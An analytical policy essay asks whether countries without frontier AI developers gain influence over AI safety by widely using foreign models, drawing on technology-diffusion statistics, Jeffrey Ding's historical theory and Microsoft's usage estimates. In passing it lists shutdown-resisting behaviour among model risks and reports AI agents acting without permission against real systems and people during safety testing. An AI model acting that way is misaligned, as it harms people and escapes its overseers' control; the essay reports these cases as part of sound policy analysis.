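# Do Middle Powers Gain Influence over Frontier AI Safety by Using AI Instead of Building It?

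## What is claimed, and the terms of the question

A few companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States and China. In most other countries, hospitals, banks, factories and ministries pay for access to these models or run models whose makers have published them for anyone to download. Governments there have to decide how much money and effort to put into training their own models and how much into helping their economies use foreign ones.

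They also have a stake in how carefully the foreign companies work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists offensive hacking, behaviour that resists correction or shutdown, and real help towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among the risks of the newest models. Any of these can harm people in countries that had no part in building the model.

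A common piece of advice to middle powers is to stop worrying about building AI and concentrate on using it. Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern give Britain and Canada this advice in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. They also propose that the two countries buy AI together, partly for the bargaining power. Such advice can contain two different claims.

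Claim A is that a country gains more from using AI widely than from building it. Claim B is that wide use gives a country influence over how safely frontier developers build their models.

Claim B does not follow from claim A. A bakery that replaces its old ovens with electric ones might bake twice as much bread with the same staff and make a good profit using electricity that somebody else generates. The owner still has no say in how often the power company inspects its boilers. Cancelling the contract would close the bakery and cost the power company almost nothing. If anything, the owner has less bargaining power than before, because a business that cannot run without its ovens cannot credibly threaten to switch them off. The baker can at least vote for the government that regulates the power station, while a foreign ministry buying American AI has no vote for the government that regulates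 its supplier.

Gaining a lot from a product does not automatically give a customer a say. The customer needs leverage, which is the ability to make another party act differently by controlling something that party stands to lose. A customer may have leverage because it is very large or because it can go elsewhere. A rich country might get disappointing economic results from AI and still be so large a market that developers change their plans to keep it.

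Claim A is also ambiguous. It can mean that countries that adopt a technology do as well as, or better than, the countries that invent it. Or it can mean only that a government with a fixed budget gets more by helping its factories and hospitals use foreign models than by training a model itself. Spending on use could be the better choice for Canada even if the inventing countries always end up richer, provided Canada had no realistic chance of joining them.

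### Which countries are middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, but not all in the same way. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used it in January 2025 for "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". His examples included Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea, so he was using "advanced" loosely.

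Schwab and colleagues drop wealth as the test and define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but is still important as a market, as a rule-maker or in international talks. They take their threshold for hosting a frontier developer from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers. A country meets this condition if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip performing a quadrillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 20,000 such chips running together without a break would need about two months.

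Which countries count as middle powers depends on the definition. Leicht's leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which Schwab and colleagues include because both are drafting unusually demanding duties for AI providers. The definition in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) falls between the other two, covering countries that have substantial institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI.

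For claim B, the relevant criterion is whether a state hosts a frontier developer. A host state can pass laws that bind the developer, so its influence is not evidence of what customers can do. For claim A, size and income also matter, because a country needs firms and public services that can use the technology. A middle power is therefore best understood as a state, or the EU acting as one, that has a sizeable economy or regulatory weight and hosts no frontier developer. An adopter state is a middle power considered as a user and buyer of AI built by others.

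The 10^26 threshold is fixed while the frontier moves, so it is better for identifying who is clearly below the frontier than who has reached it. A French or Korean company could cross it next year and still be well behind the best American models. Its government would then no longer count as a middle power under that definition, even though it had gained no influence over the leading companies.

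France and Canada are closest to the frontier. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall short on estimated computing. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) places them in a wider effort, from Germany to Japan and the United Arab Emirates, to build "sovereign" alternatives to American and Chinese systems. But Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out. A French rule that bound only Mistral would not change the frontier.

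Britain is harder to place. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's leading models, has its headquarters in London, and a RUSI publication calls it the only leading Western frontier lab outside the US. Britain fails the test if DeepMind counts as the developer, but passes if the developer is Google, a Californian company. Schwab and colleagues keep Britain on their list, which seems right, since the American parent has final control. But when Britain gets something from Google, the reason may be the London laboratory rather than the number of British people who use the product.

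The EU raises a different problem, double counting. It acts as one state when it writes rules for its single market, and Schwab and colleagues treat it as their twentieth jurisdiction, next to France and Germany. On most other matters, such as equipping hospitals and armies, member states act separately. A concession that a developer makes because of an EU law counts as the EU's influence, even when a French minister announces it.

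### Where developers decide on safety

Frontier developers make choices that bear on safety from the start of training until long after a model is on sale.

In training, the company feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, code and images, then trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as following instructions and refusing some requests. These choices largely determine what the model can do, and they carry over to every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues give the example that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but if it can, users can produce them wherever the model is available.

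Testing comes next, or ought to overlap with training. Staff and outside specialists try to find out whether the model can break into computer networks, guide a novice towards a pathogen, or get around the limits placed on it. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the EU's code of practice for the largest models sets out a procedure to follow before a release or a significant update. The developer identifies the serious risks, estimates how likely and how bad each one is, decides whether the level of risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not.

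Security means protecting the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards.

The company then decides whether to release the model, when, to whom, and with which filters. A developer can withdraw a model later if it sells access from its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. The developer's home government can intervene at this stage in a way no customer can. In June 2026, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all its users. The next stage is monitoring, when the company watches for misuse, closes accounts, repairs faults and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

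Most of this happens before a foreign customer has seen the model, and some of the danger arises then too. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. A state whose only threat is to close its market can influence this stage indirectly at best, by refusing a finished model unless the developer trained and tested it in a certain way. That can work in principle. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that it works in practice, but accepts that entry conditions for a vital market amount to regulation of development if a company has to change how it develops models to meet them.

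This is why it matters whether a state obtains a model-level change or a local one. A model-level change is a change to the model, or to its testing or release, and so it reaches users everywhere. Examples are retraining a model so that it no longer helps with a class of cyberattack, or delaying a worldwide launch to run another round of tests. A local change affects a product, setting or document in one country only, such as an age check at sign-up, a feature switched off, or a risk report supplied to customers in that market. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether anything is different for a user in a third country that made no demand.

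Documentation duties are hard to classify as local or model-level. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI rules will spread less easily than Europe's data-protection law did. To meet that law, firms rebuilt the systems that stored and handled personal data, and had little reason to keep a weaker set running elsewhere. By contrast, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give fuller documents only to Europeans, which costs little because the expensive part, the model, already exists. Others hold that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much. Both arguments can be right about different duties. A duty to hand over a report is local if the company already had the results, but model-level if the company has to run new tests to write the report and acts on what it finds.

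### Who believes what

Those who want deployment first, such as writers at RUSI, argue that a model close to the best is good enough for most purposes, with the exception of some military uses, and that the gains come from fitting it into existing work. The Tony Blair Institute argues much the same, with an emphasis on open-source models. Both are making claim A and at most imply claim B.

Others think middle powers can shape frontier AI through markets and rules. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, lists these countries' assets: places in the chip and robotics supply chains, capital and market power, diplomatic reach, and skilled officials and researchers. The list is persuasive, but only market power has much to do with using AI. If the Netherlands won a concession because it makes machines that chip factories need,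 that would be evidence that suppliers have power, but it would not support claim B.

Leicht is the best-known sceptic about outside pressure on frontier development, because he argues that a developer who finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. Yet he is also an adviser to the Astralis call. He has reservations about claim A too. He has warned that early profits from cheap bought-in intelligence may not last, and compares them to the earnings of weavers, who did well from factory-made yarn until the power loom arrived.

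A last group wants middle powers to build AI together. A post on the OECD's AI policy site argues for a multinational project that could attract scientists uneasy about closed corporate labs. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht put the cost of a joint frontier model at about $500 billion over four years and thought the project would probably not happen.

### Four questions for every case

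Claims of influence are easy to make because a minister and a company may both have reasons to call a meeting a success. Four questions help sort these claims.

1. What did the state demand? Safety pressure is action meant to change how a developer trains, tests, secures, releases or monitors its models. Many orders to AI companies concern privacy, copyright or competition, and a company can obey all of them without making a dangerous model any less dangerous.

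2. What did the developer change? A signed pledge or a new office in the capital settles little. A test that the company had not run before, a postponed launch or a withdrawn capability is much better evidence.

3. Was it a model-level or a local change? Suppose a government blocks a chatbot until the company adds an age check for users in that country. The government has won, and children there may be better off. The model is the same as before.

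4. Would it have happened anyway? Suppose instead that a government demands tests for help with biological weapons, and the developer hands over results from tests it had long planned. The change reaches everyone, but the government did not cause it.

The last question is the hardest, and the EU's code shows why. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the code's safety measures with what leading companies were already doing or had voluntarily promised. Where the two match, the EU may only have written down existing practice. CSET, however, judged that the safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice. Leicht asks how much the code adds to California's law, which already covers large frontier developers. But the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year before California passed its law, so the European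 rules may have influenced California's. A rule that only repeats what companies do today could also matter later, if it stops one of them from dropping an expensive test when a rival gets ahead.

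## Statistics on two centuries of adoption lags

Most countries have always used technology invented elsewhere. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *Technology Diffusion* (2014) notes that a few countries do most of the world's research and development, while companies elsewhere mainly want access to better existing technology. Claim A can therefore be checked against a long record. If using matters more than building, countries that adopted new technologies early or used them heavily should have done well, whether or not they invented anything.

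### Counting the years behind

The simplest measure is the usage lag, the number of years since the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *World Technology Usage Lags*, 2006). Uruguay in 1990 generated as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

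Kilowatt-hours and tractors are different units, but adoption lags measured in years can be compared across technologies. The same method works for income. China's income per head in 2000 matched the American level of 1894, and France and Japan were 14 years behind the United States.

Comin and colleagues calculated usage lags for ten technologies across 185 countries. The average lag was 66 years for cars in 1990, 18 years for personal computers in 2002 and 9 years for the internet in 2002. Part of that decline arises because they date the internet from 1983, so no country could have been more than 19 years behind in 2002. Countries far behind in electricity in 1950 also tended to be far behind in internet use half a century later, with a correlation of 0.81. That looks more like the effect of something lasting about a country, such as its schools or government, than bad luck with one technology.

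### Late arrival and light use

A usage lag doesn't distinguish between a country that received a technology late and one that received it on time but never used it much. The following hypothetical example has three countries and a machine invented in year 0.

| Machines per 1,000 people | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
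| Late country | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Light user | 5 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The late country's curve is the leader's curve moved 20 years to the right. The light user has half as many machines as the leader at every date, so on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, its curve is the leader's curve moved straight down.

In year 40, the late country and the light user both have 50 machines per 1,000 people and a usage lag of 20 years. By year 60, the late country has caught up, while the light user is 40 years behind and its lag is growing by a year every year.

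In year 40, the late country's curve is still climbing steeply, while the light user's has levelled off. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, base their estimates on this difference in slope. They assume that each technology spreads along a curve of the same shape everywhere, but that countries join it at different dates and heights. Better versions of a technology keep appearing, and the curve flattens because each one adds less when a country already has many.

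In a 2008 draft of the article they give the equation, which with their chosen constants filled in is:

log of use = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃ [0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)]

Here y is the logarithm of the country's GDP, y − l is the logarithm of GDP per head, t is the current year and T is the year the technology arrived. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. β₁ sets the height of the curve and differs by country. β₂ and β₃ are the same everywhere, and Comin and Hobijn estimate them from American data, which they trust most. Only the term ln(t − T) depends on the arrival date. It grows by roughly 1/(t − T) a year, so it adds about ten times as much growth in a country ten years after arrival as in one a hundred years after.

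For steam and motor ships, the method estimates arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates are inferred from the bend of a curve, not taken from port records. The curve fits Japan badly because the model does not account for the Second World War, which destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the draft, the average was 47 years, and 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data produced a usable lag. Most of the rejected estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention. The usable lags shrank steadily over the two centuries, by 4.3 years for every decade that a technology was newer.

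### From lags to income

Comin and Hobijn also estimate how much of the world's income inequality these delays could explain. In their model, a country that adopts technologies one year later than America should be about 2% poorer, and a country 20 years behind should be about a third poorer. Across 123 countries, the predicted income gaps were about a quarter of the actual ones, so Comin and Hobijn conclude that differences in adoption account for at least 25% of differences in income per head. They say "at least" because data on old technologies are scarce for poor countries, which probably makes those countries' lags look shorter than they were.

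The predicted and actual gaps were about the same size among rich industrialised countries. That group includes several middle powers, so the timing of adoption may matter more to them than the 25% suggests.

But this accounting exercise cannot show that shorter lags caused higher incomes. To estimate the lags, Comin and Hobijn assume that a country's income affects how much it uses each technology, but that no single technology has much effect on its income. In their analysis of inequality, they treat all the lags together as a source of income. Both assumptions can hold because technologies make up a large part of an economy together but only a small part individually. Still, good schools or reliable banks could both shorten a country's lags and raise its income, and the calculation would attribute the whole gain to the lags.

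The country histories in the draft are more encouraging for claim A. In 1870 Japan's income per head was 42% of the average for the rich countries that now make up the OECD, and it had been about as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships. It then adopted twentieth-century inventions sooner than the average OECD country, and by 1980 its income per head was 26% above their average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which like Japan did not begin as leading inventors, often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as fast as the OECD countries.

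Japan and South Korea also became major makers of cars and electronics, though, so their growth does not separate the effect of using technology from that of building it. Adopters may also have needed help. In *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the war had also sped up their adoption of new technologies, and that this acceleration was correlated with American aid and technical assistance. If the aid mattered, the adopters' success depended partly on the goodwill of the leading inventor's government.

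### Why intensity matters more now

Comin and Hobijn let the height of each country's curve vary but focused on the arrival date. Comin and Mestieri (2018) estimated both in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* They call the height "intensity of use", which is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the fact that richer countries buy more of most things. In their sample of 139 countries and 25 technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, the average adoption lag was 42 years.

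Comin and Mestieri compare 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with everyone else. Adoption lags fell in both groups but faster outside the West, so they converged. The gap in intensity of use widened. By the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western level. Carried forward to a technology invented in 1983, the same trend gives about a quarter.

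To see how these trends affected incomes, they put the estimates into a growth model and ran it from the Industrial Revolution to 2000. In the model, the income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.95 after 1820, about three-quarters of the 3.9 in the historical data. They then ran the model again with one of the two trends switched off.

When only adoption lags changed and intensity of use stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income gap widened by 16% by 1900, compared with 32% in the full model. Lags therefore account for about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. By 2000, the gap in this simulation had almost returned to its 1820 level because lags in poorer countries had shortened so much. When lags were held at their pre-industrial level instead, the gap grew 3.5-fold. In the twentieth century, then, shorter lags narrowed the income gap while less intensive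 use of technology in poorer countries widened it.

Comin and Mestieri do not know why use diverged. They checked whether later inventions needed more capital or were more often general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, keep improving and have uses in most industries. Neither explanation looked promising. Their results may persuade a finance minister that heavy use matters, but they do not show which policies produce it.

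### Newer technologies

The most recent extension of this work is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They add electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. They find an average adoption lag of 41 years, with a range from 117 years for spindles to 2 for 4G. Only 57% of their estimates were usable.

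Fink and colleagues' headline figure for intensity is that developing economies use technologies about 53% as much as advanced ones. That seems too high, because the average used to calculate it includes the advanced economies. When the researchers separate the two groups in a regression, they get 44%.

They also find that the gap in intensity widens with each newer invention for technologies invented before 1990, as Comin and Mestieri found, but narrows for those invented later. On 4G, developing economies reach 135% of the advanced level. However, the later technologies are only 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data on them count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who own no phone. The result shows that mobile companies built networks quickly in poorer countries. It is weaker evidence about how much people there use them, so it offers little reassurance to late adopters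 of AI.

Not all recent technologies arrive quickly. Fink and colleagues put the lag at 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars, partly because they date the inventions from a laboratory cell in 1954 and a General Motors prototype in 1973. The length of a lag depends on the start date, which is uncertain for AI. Access to chatbots, however, clearly crossed borders fast. Fink and colleagues report that the American share of traffic to generative AI fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month.

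### What follows for middle powers

These studies support the modest version of claim A. New technologies now reach most countries within years instead of generations, and countries differ more in how much they use a technology than in when they get it. This gives governments some reason to put additional money into hospitals, firms and training, and less reason to worry about getting a model a few months sooner.

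The lag data give much less support to the stronger claim that adopters do as well as inventors. None of these economists sorts countries into inventors and adopters. According to Comin and Hobijn, most of the major technologies came from the United States or Britain, which also adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world. If inventing a technology helps a country use it early, that advantage would appear in the lag data as a benefit of early use.

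The lesson about heavy use also applies more directly to Kenya or Nigeria than to Canada or France, because most of the variation in intensity lies between rich and poor countries. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity against the Western average, so the Western countries as a group show no trend by construction, and their paper does little to explain why one rich country pulls ahead of another.

Rich countries sometimes use an American technology more than Americans do. In 2002, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Singapore and Sweden had more internet users per person than the United States, and almost all of Western Europe had more mobile phones per person. In 2000, France's income lagged that of the United States by 14 years, and having more phones did not make France the richer country. Counts of users or machines don't measure what people do with them, so an unused computer counts the same as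 one that runs a warehouse.

These statistics provide no evidence on claim B. They measure how many telephones or computers a country had, not whether its government ever got a manufacturer to change the design. Canada's lead in internet users in 2002 might have given its government some influence over American technology companies or none, and the adoption lag would be the same either way.

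## Comparative history: inventors and adopters in three industrial revolutions

Unlike the economists who measure adoption lags, political scientists who study how one great power overtakes another sort countries into inventors and adopters, and most of them have attributed dominance to invention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* uses Daniel Drezner of Tufts University to represent this view. He wrote that great powers came to dominate "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A leading sector is a new industry that grows much faster than the rest of the economy, as cotton textiles did in Britain in the late eighteenth century.

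Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if people elsewhere invented it. His argument comes close to the strong form of claim A. He first worked it out in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021).

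### What makes a technology general-purpose

In Ding's definition, a general-purpose technology improves steadily, comes to be used in most industries, and becomes more valuable as people invent other things to go with it. For example, factory owners gained little from attaching one large electric motor to the shafts and belts of an old steam mill. They gained more by giving each machine its own small motor and laying out the floor in the order of the work, which required new machines, new buildings and people who knew how to plan them.

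Ding leaves out the car, which he thinks has too few distinct uses, though some scholars include it. He also leaves out the Haber-Bosch process, which made nitrogen fertiliser widely available and transformed farming but does only one job. He sets such inventions aside because every advanced country can adopt a ready-made solution quickly, so none gains much of a lead.

Scholars disagree about which technologies are general-purpose. Ding cites a 2008 review by Field of eleven studies that together named 26 technologies, of which only steam, electricity and information technology appeared in all eleven. Scholars agree no more about leading sectors, the rival concept. Ding compared five studies and found 15 candidates, of which only cotton textiles and chemicals appeared in all five.

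### How spreading a technology could produce leadership

In Ding's account, a general-purpose technology has little effect on national productivity for decades, because early versions are crude and the inventions that make it useful do not exist yet. Firms in one industry after another then adapt it to their own work. The gain in each industry may be modest, but the gains add up across the economy.

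The speed of this process depends on a large supply of ordinary engineers with links to both scientists and firms. Breweries, shipyards and other trades need different things from the same technology, and a few brilliant researchers cannot adapt it for all of them. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". A country that builds this infrastructure better than its rivals keeps its productivity growing faster than theirs for years and eventually passes them.

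The two theories lead to different expectations about the same history:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When a technology matters most | Early, while its industry is new | After decades of gradual spread |
| How a country gets ahead | Monopoly profits from inventing | Wider and better use |
| Where growth happens | A few new industries | Many industries |
| Whom a country must train | Top scientists and experts | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

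Ding compared these expectations with events in 1780–1840, 1870–1914 and 1960–2000. Supporters of the older theory regard all three periods as good evidence for it, so the choice of cases favoured that theory. He used several measures of productivity because any single one can mislead. In the early 1800s, for instance, American factory workers already produced more per head than British ones, while Britain led on the other measures. He concedes that some tests leave room for subjective judgement, such as whether a technology had its main effect "early" or "late".

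### Britain and mechanisation

In explaining Britain's lead, Ding gives more weight than the older account does to iron, which machine-makers could use in almost every trade, and to the spread of machinery well beyond textiles. The older account credits the profits of a few fast-growing industries, above all cotton. On that account, steam power should have made a large contribution before 1815, but Ding argues that the industrial surge came later.

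Ding attributes Britain's advantage to its supply of mechanics. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and trade associations supported a large class of engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. The point about trade associations comes from Drezner's summary of Ding's book in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of four reviews in the journal *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding.

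Ding does not claim that this fully explains Britain's rise. In a podcast interview published by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels trade policy think tank, he said he was asking only how technology drove the rise, if it did.

### Machine tools against chemicals

By 1900 Germany had made famous breakthroughs in chemistry and had an excellent system of scientific education, but the United States became the productivity leader. Ding found that electricity and chemicals, which most scholars count among the period's general-purpose technologies, were still in the early stages of spreading in 1900. They came too late to explain most of America's industrial rise.

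Ding credits machine tools instead, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to exact sizes. With good enough tools, a factory can make parts so alike that any one fits any copy of the product. Gunmakers used the method first, and makers of sewing machines and bicycles adopted it later. In Ding's account, no country had a monopoly on inventing these tools, and the United States got ahead by using them more widely and by training more mechanical engineers of average skill to work with them.

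Some scholars argue instead that America's abundant natural resources made machine-heavy production profitable, while Britain, with fewer resources, had good reason to mechanise more slowly. Ding treats this as a rival explanation he has to rule out.

Germany's chemical industry did not put it in first place, but Ding describes both Germany and America as overtaking Britain in this period. A theory about which country comes first is a poor guide to whether second place is worth having, and most middle powers would be delighted with Germany's result.

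### Japan and the computer

In the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund. Japan's leading industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, so on the older theory Japan should have taken the lead.

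Japan's catch-up with the United States in income and productivity stalled in the 1990s, just as the gap between the two countries in computer use widened. Ding attributes this to American universities having made computer science an ordinary degree, which gave firms in many industries people who could put computers to use. The historian Victor Seow summarises the case by saying that computers did not change services in Japan deeply enough to raise productivity across the economy.

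David Kang, who studies international relations at the University of Southern California, doubts that computers explain much of this. He argues that Japan's economy was never likely to overtake that of the United States, because Japan had far fewer people, and that its governments put off reforms for decades. Ding replies that he measures power by the size and efficiency of an economy, not by population. Japan came close on those measures in the early 1990s, when its income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%.

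That answers the point about population but not the one about reform. Kang calculates that Japan's economy grew only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. A slump that long probably had several causes, and slow computerisation may have been one of its effects.

The United States also built much of what it used. Microsoft and Intel supplied the software and chips for most of the world's personal computers, and Ding acknowledges that many scholars read this period as evidence for the older theory.

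The winner in each of his cases was a major inventor as well as a major user. America's use of machine tools comes closest to an adopter overtaking an inventor, since British engineers had built many of the early ones, but American inventors then improved them greatly. So the cases are good evidence that invention without wide use is not enough, but much weaker evidence that a country can win through wide use alone.

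The book also has a statistical chapter, which looks at whether software-engineering training goes with computerisation across many more countries. The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen describe it as a check on whether the theory holds beyond the great powers, and Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence in its favour. This chapter is probably the most useful part of the book for a government in Ottawa or Seoul, because training is something a government can change. But it covers what makes a country a heavy user of computers, not whether heavy users then catch up with the countries that make computers.

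### The diffusion deficit

Ding (2023) also describes countries with a "diffusion deficit", which are good at producing new inventions (innovation capacity) but bad at spreading them through the economy (diffusion capacity). In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, written testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he writes that the two capacities usually go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it and outsiders find it hard to absorb know-how that the pioneers never wrote down.

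The Soviet Union is his historical example. He said that assessments based on its inventions overestimated its scientific and technological capabilities in the decades after the Second World War, and that considering how well it spread those inventions would have given a more balanced picture.

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that observers are making the same mistake about China by focusing debates about its rise on its ability to produce new inventions. For the Senate committee, he divided the indicators in WIPO's 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into the two kinds of capacity.

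| Average world rank, 2020 | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

The split depends on how Ding chose to sort the indicators, and the figures predate the current generation of AI. They also pose a problem for claim A. The United States' average rank of about 27 means that many smaller countries did better on these measures, yet none of them has overtaken it. Their capacity to absorb technology may help explain why they are rich, but it has not made them leaders.

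A figure that Ding quotes in the same testimony is more encouraging for middle powers. In *Technology spillover through trade and TFP convergence*, Madsen (2007) used 135 years of data from the rich countries of the OECD to estimate that 93% of their growth in total factor productivity over the past century came from knowledge imported through trade. Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

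If that is even roughly right, nearly every rich country owes most of its progress to foreigners, and the reliance on other people's inventions that worries some governments is normal. But in an earlier version of the study, Madsen found that although imported knowledge helped the OECD countries converge, the benefit was spread very unevenly among them.

Importing knowledge is also different from buying a service. A Japanese engineer who took apart an American radio in 1955 could learn how to make a better one. A Toronto hospital that pays for access to a model on an American company's servers gets useful answers but learns little about how to build the model. Madsen's 93% may therefore overstate what a country can expect from using AI this way.

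### Objections

Drezner's main objection is that economists recognise general-purpose technologies only afterwards, so knowing that such technologies decide which countries lead gives policymakers little help. Ding answers that researchers have begun to identify them early, for example by counting the fields whose patents use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is now weaker for AI, since firms and public services in many fields already use it. But Seow warns that it is hard to judge how deeply they use it, because governments decide what counts as successful uptake and systems that look coherent overall are often patchy in detail.

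Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, takes decades, and requires politicians to make sacrifices now for gains that will come under their successors. Ding largely accepts this and suggests one reason it is difficult. Policies that favour a single industry benefit a small, concentrated group, while the benefits of training engineers for every industry are scattered across the economy. This may be why governments find it easier to fund a national AI company than to pay for technicians in thousands of small firms. On the problem of patience, Ding says scholars can at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as turning away foreign students who would have joined the country's pool of engineers.

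Wei and Solingen raise the objection that matters most for adopter states. They ask whether reliance on foreign platforms and standards could become a bottleneck, and why a dominant power would let its technology spread to others. Ding's reply covers institutions, Japan and the book's usefulness to policymakers, but does not address either question.

His historical cases give him little reason to address them. A mill owner who bought a foreign lathe in 1850 owned it and could keep using it if the two governments quarrelled. A firm that uses an AI model over the internet needs the supplier's continued consent, which is how an American directive could cut off all of Anthropic's customers from two models in June 2026. Users who have downloaded an open model are closer to the mill owner's position.

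### Great powers and other kinds of power

Ding limits his conclusions to great powers at the technological frontier. In his thesis he warns that countries may catch up in a different way than they pull ahead. He adds that even technologically advanced small states may differ from great powers, because a large economy can more easily spread its efforts over many industries. Every country in his historical cases ranked among the top six in the world on a measure that combines economic size and efficiency. Britain, Germany and Japan now count as middle powers, but in the periods Ding studied they were making the new technologies themselves.

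He also told the Senate committee that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on control over global supply chains, military power or prestige. For those, he said, it may be right to look first at who invents. He added one exception, that an army may be first to field a new weapon but slow to equip all its units with it.

Claim B is about influence over developers, which is much closer to control over supply chains than to economic growth. Daniel Greene's 2026 review of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* opens with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which he calls perhaps the most structurally important firm in the global economy. Other governments court TSMC because it makes chips they need, and would do so even if Taiwan's own firms used few computers.

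## Measurements of who uses AI now

Ding's figures on diffusion capacity date from 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT were available to the public. Several organisations now measure AI use by country, but each covers only part of it. Microsoft measures use on Windows computers, AI developers measure use by their own customers, and statistical offices rely on what people and firms report.

### Microsoft's estimate

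Microsoft publishes the broadest set of figures, which give the share of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Microsoft uses anonymised records from Windows computers to calculate the share of users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, then adjusts that share to account for people with other computers, people with no computer, and phone use.

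Suppose half of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 60% of its working-age people have a computer. The method estimates that 30% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If the country's phones carry as much web traffic as its computers, the method assumes that 30% use AI on a phone too. It also assumes that the two groups overlap only by chance, so it subtracts the 9% who would be in both and estimates that 51% use AI.

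Phones account for 21 of those 51 points, and Microsoft has not observed AI use on any phones. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than average to use it on a phone too, which would make the total too high. If everyone in the example who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the correct total would be 30%.

Parts of Europe present a different problem because most Windows users there refuse to share their data. For any country with a below-average sharing rate, Misra and colleagues mix the country's own result with the world average. A country with half the average sharing rate gets a figure that is half its own and half the world's. This understates AI use in privacy-minded countries where use is above the world average. Denmark's figure was lower than its income would predict. Misra and colleagues suggest public attitudes,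 education or regulation as possible reasons, but the mixing could produce the same result if many Danes opt out. Data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China are also thin.

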